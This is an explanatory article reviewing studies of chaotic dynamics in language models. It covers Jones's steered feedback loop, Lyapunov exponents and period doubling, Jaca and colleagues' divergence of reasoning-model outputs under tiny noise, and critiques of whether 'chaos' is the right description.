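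By this criterion, about 30 per cent of the settings in the most detailed map were chaotic. When Jones ran a random sample of these chaotic settings for 100,000 steps, 74 per cent never settled into repetition. Most of the others were irregular for a long time before entering a repeating loop. Chaos also appeared in larger models from three families, with up to 72 billion weights. Temperature alone, without steering, produced chaos in 11 of 14 models. The prompt did not need to be meaningful, since some prompts were just a single random list of numbers.

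Small changes in the settings switched the loop between repetition and chaos. At one temperature and a steering strength of 0.0642, the most probable tokens were "The existence" paragraph after paragraph. At 0.0652, the paragraphs alternated irregularly between "The question" and "The existence". From a different starting state, the loop produced "is it is it" at both strengths.

#### Where the growth comes from

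The derivative of the loop determines how much one step stretches a small difference. Jones shows that it is a product of three factors:

DF = (1/T) · Σₚ · J

T is the temperature. J is the derivative of the network, which measures how much its final internal state changes when its input changes. Σₚ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's next-token probabilities, which is large when several tokens with different embeddings compete. (This form applies to models that use the same embeddings for input and output. Others need a slightly different covariance.)

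For two tokens whose embeddings are the numbers 0 and 1, the covariance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the second token. This is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99 per cent. The loop can therefore be about 25 times as sensitive in the first case as in the second.

The formula also explains why chaos depends on temperature. At very high temperatures, 1/T is small, and Jones proves that the loop always settles to a single fixed state. At very low temperatures, one token usually has nearly all the probability, so the covariance shrinks faster than 1/T grows. In four long runs without steering, chaos appeared only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9.

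In the smallest model, most of the growth that steering added came from competition between tokens. At the same temperature, the output stage stretched differences about 13 times as much per step in chaotic loops as in loops with almost no steering, while the rest of the network contributed about the same in both. Jones proves that a loop of this type still needs the rest of the network to cycle or become chaotic.

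#### Forecasts from the network's derivatives

Mathematicians have studied for decades how simple maps become chaotic, and Jones tested whether their theory applies to the language model. In one case, a repeating loop vanishes as the steering strength passes a critical value. Just beyond that value, the state still slows down near the place where the loop used to be. If v is its position there and ε is the distance beyond the critical value, one circuit of the former loop moves the state by about |a|ε + |b|v². The number of circuits it needs to get through is then

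n ≈ ∫ dv / (|a|ε + |b|v²) = (2/κ) arctan(0.1/κ), where κ = √(|ab|ε)

The 0.1 comes from the width of the region Jones chose to time. Jones calculated a and b from the network's derivatives instead of fitting them to observed passages. At the first such point |ab| was about 123, so ε = 0.000003 gives κ ≈ 0.019 and a predicted n ≈ 144, which matches the 144 circuits the network took.

Jones then used this formula to forecast the times of 48 passages at four new points before running them. Of these, 42 were within one circuit of the predicted time. The other six, all at the same point, were 3 to 5 per cent shorter than predicted. In the first round of 24, the formula was only the secondary forecast, and the primary one, which counted separate steps, missed once. Jones made the formula primary for the second round, where it was right 18 times out of 24 and so failed the test, which required every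 forecast to be right.

Another prediction concerns period doubling. As Jones changed the steering strength, a three-step loop became a six-step loop, then a 12-step loop and so on, until it became chaotic. The physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum had shown that in a large class of maps, which includes the logistic map, the intervals between successive doublings shrink by a factor that approaches 4.6692. The last ratio Jones measured was 4.6688.

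The chaos also seems to be low-dimensional. Jones measured the four largest of the 896 exponents at three chaotic settings. Only one was positive at each, and the set of states the loop visited had an estimated dimension between 1.1 and 1.5. This suggests that one or two variables might describe much of the motion, but Jones has not proved that this reduction works for the whole loop.

Researchers still cannot forecast the exact path far ahead. In the most chaotic unsteered loops of models with 7 and 8 billion weights, a difference of one part in a million grows as large as the state itself within about 15 to 50 steps. Jones concludes that even completely understanding how the network computes one step would not be enough to predict a long run. The logistic map has the same limitation, even though people understand it completely.

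#### Rounding and hidden chaos

Jones tested whether the loops amplify rounding differences from batching by running each of 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice from the same start, changing only the batch layout. The text diverged in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones. The chaotic runs separated at about the time expected from their Lyapunov exponents. When Jones kept the shapes of the calculations fixed, the two runs were identical to the last bit in every case.

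This clear contrast depends on 64-bit arithmetic. In the 16-bit BF16 format, almost all the loops separated within one or two steps, including the periodic ones, so two runs diverging in that format does not show that the loop is chaotic.

Text can also be predictable when the state behind it is chaotic. When steering towards hostility, Jones found 65 chaotic settings at which the most probable tokens repeated exactly for all 2,000 steps. In one of them, the loop kept producing the same seven tokens while the probability of the last one varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating.

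### Chaos in written reasoning

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied a case closer to ordinary use. They ran a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights on prompts such as a request to review ways to travel between the stars. At each step, the model read its whole answer so far and chose the most probable token. For each prompt, the team added slightly different random noise to the embeddings, about as little as the 16-bit arithmetic allowed, and compared the resulting answers.

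In roughly 90 per cent of pairs, the two answers began with the same tokens. Until the answers differed, the noise was visible only in the network's internal states, where the difference sometimes shrank. Once a token differed, each model continued from its own version, and the answers quickly diverged. Because the distance between answers grew in jumps, an exponential curve usually fitted it poorly. Jaca and colleagues accept that discrete tokens prevent a robust overall estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, and suggest measuring the time until the first different token instead.

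A single threshold can produce a jump like this without chaos. Suppose a program opens one book if a number is below 0.5 and another if it is above. Inputs of 0.4999 and 0.5001 then give different texts, although the program amplifies the difference only once. A language model has a threshold at every token, so a small difference can change the output at many points, but the observed jumps do not show that differences grow exponentially between jumps.

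The team also tracked the noise through the network's layers. Attention and the layers of neurons can both amplify it, while normalisation, which rescales the activity between them, limits it. In the middle of the network, the size of the disturbance was almost exactly proportional to that of the original noise (a fitted exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007). Any smooth function responds this way to small enough changes, so the result does not distinguish a chaotic network from a stable one.

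A more informative experiment limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to. When each token could attend only to itself, the answers never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost at once. With medium windows, they often never diverged, because the noisy prompt dropped out of view after the model had written enough identical tokens. With long windows, the prompt stayed in view and the answers diverged after a delay. This is good evidence that attention carries the disturbance forward. It also shows that the model has to keep rereading the noise for the answers to diverge, unlike the logistic map, in which an initial difference keeps growing by itself.

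#### Recurrence and dimension

Two further tests checked for the geometry of chaos. A recurrence plot marks every pair of moments at which a system is in nearly the same state. Periodic systems produce long diagonal lines, and chaotic ones produce many short lines because similar stretches soon diverge. Jaca and colleagues set the threshold so that 3 or 5 per cent of pairs counted as similar. The first layer's plots looked almost random, while the last layer's contained many short diagonals, as well as blocks that often matched changes of topic.

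The other test estimates dimension from the share of pairs of states that lie within a distance ε of each other. If this share grows as ε^D, D is the dimension. The last layer's states seemed to occupy far fewer dimensions than the 1,536 available. But the estimate depended on how the team measured distance, so they treat it as a sign of structure rather than a precise value. When the model sampled its tokens at random, the pattern broke down in the last layer.

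Neither test rules out a simpler explanation. Any sensible essay returns to earlier topics and phrases, which would produce short diagonals, and it uses only a small part of the space of possible meanings. The team compared the states with random vectors, but a closer equivalent of surrogate data would be the same network's states while it reads essays by people, since the network's feedback doesn't produce those texts. If those states gave similar plots and dimensions, the patterns would be a property of written language and not evidence of chaos.

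#### Whether "chaos" is the right word

The use of discrete tokens does not by itself settle whether a language model can be chaotic. A model that always picks the most probable token and reads only the last 3,096 tokens, from a vocabulary of 151,936, has about 10¹⁶⁰⁴² possible inputs. Because this number is finite, the model must eventually repeat itself, so it cannot be chaotic in the strict sense. But the same is true of the logistic map on any computer, which stores a limited number of digits, and people still call that simulation chaotic.

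The stronger objection is that the usual test for chaos requires small differences that can grow step by step. Once the noisy prompt has left the context window, the texts of two runs are either identical or differ by at least one whole token. If the context instead keeps growing, the model's state gets larger at every step and never returns to an earlier value, so the long-run average that defines the Lyapunov exponent does not directly apply.

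Even a lasting difference between runs is weak evidence of chaos in ordinary generation. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) changed one token during generation, 32 times in each of three small models. The difference never disappeared, because the program does not go back and rewrite tokens.

"Sensitive dependence" is therefore a fair description of what Jaca and colleagues found. They write of signatures of chaos and "the possibility of such behavior", which is more cautious than their title.

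### The two studies side by side

| | Jones | Jaca and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads back | An average of token embeddings | The most probable token |
| Context | A fixed prompt and one replaceable input | The prompt and the whole answer so far |
| How small differences develop | They grow at a steady average rate | They stay hidden, then jump when a token changes |
| Lyapunov exponent | Positive over long but finite runs | No robust overall estimate |
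| Models | Fifteen, with most detail on one | One, plus a second for the tests of layers |

The evidence for chaos is much stronger in the artificial loop, which people do not normally use. Jones states that the results do not show ordinary sampled generation to be chaotic in this sense. How often chaos appears in the artificial loop also depends on the loop's design. When one model read its last 8 or 16 averages instead of only the last, the share of tested temperatures that produced chaos rose from a third to more than four fifths.

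Vera Zúñiga shows how easily researchers can mistake a property of such a design for a property of the model. In the experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote a ring of tokens, choosing each token based on its neighbours. Two rings that differed in one token received the same random numbers, and the growth of the difference between them gave a kind of Lyapunov exponent. The exponent varied by only 0.05 across ten models, but changing the temperature and the number of visible neighbours moved it between 0.12 and 0.80. Training did affect the exponent, which rose from slightly below zero to about 0.19 during one model's first 1,000 training steps. Vera Zúñiga therefore recommends changing the model and the design separately to see which one affects a measurement.

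Jones also used 4,000 multiplications of two-digit numbers to test whether chaos in the loop is related to the accuracy of a model's ordinary answers. The model scored 7.1 percentage points lower on the prompts that made its loop chaotic, but those problems were also harder. After Jones adjusted for difficulty, the model scored 0.15 points higher on the chaotic prompts, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.
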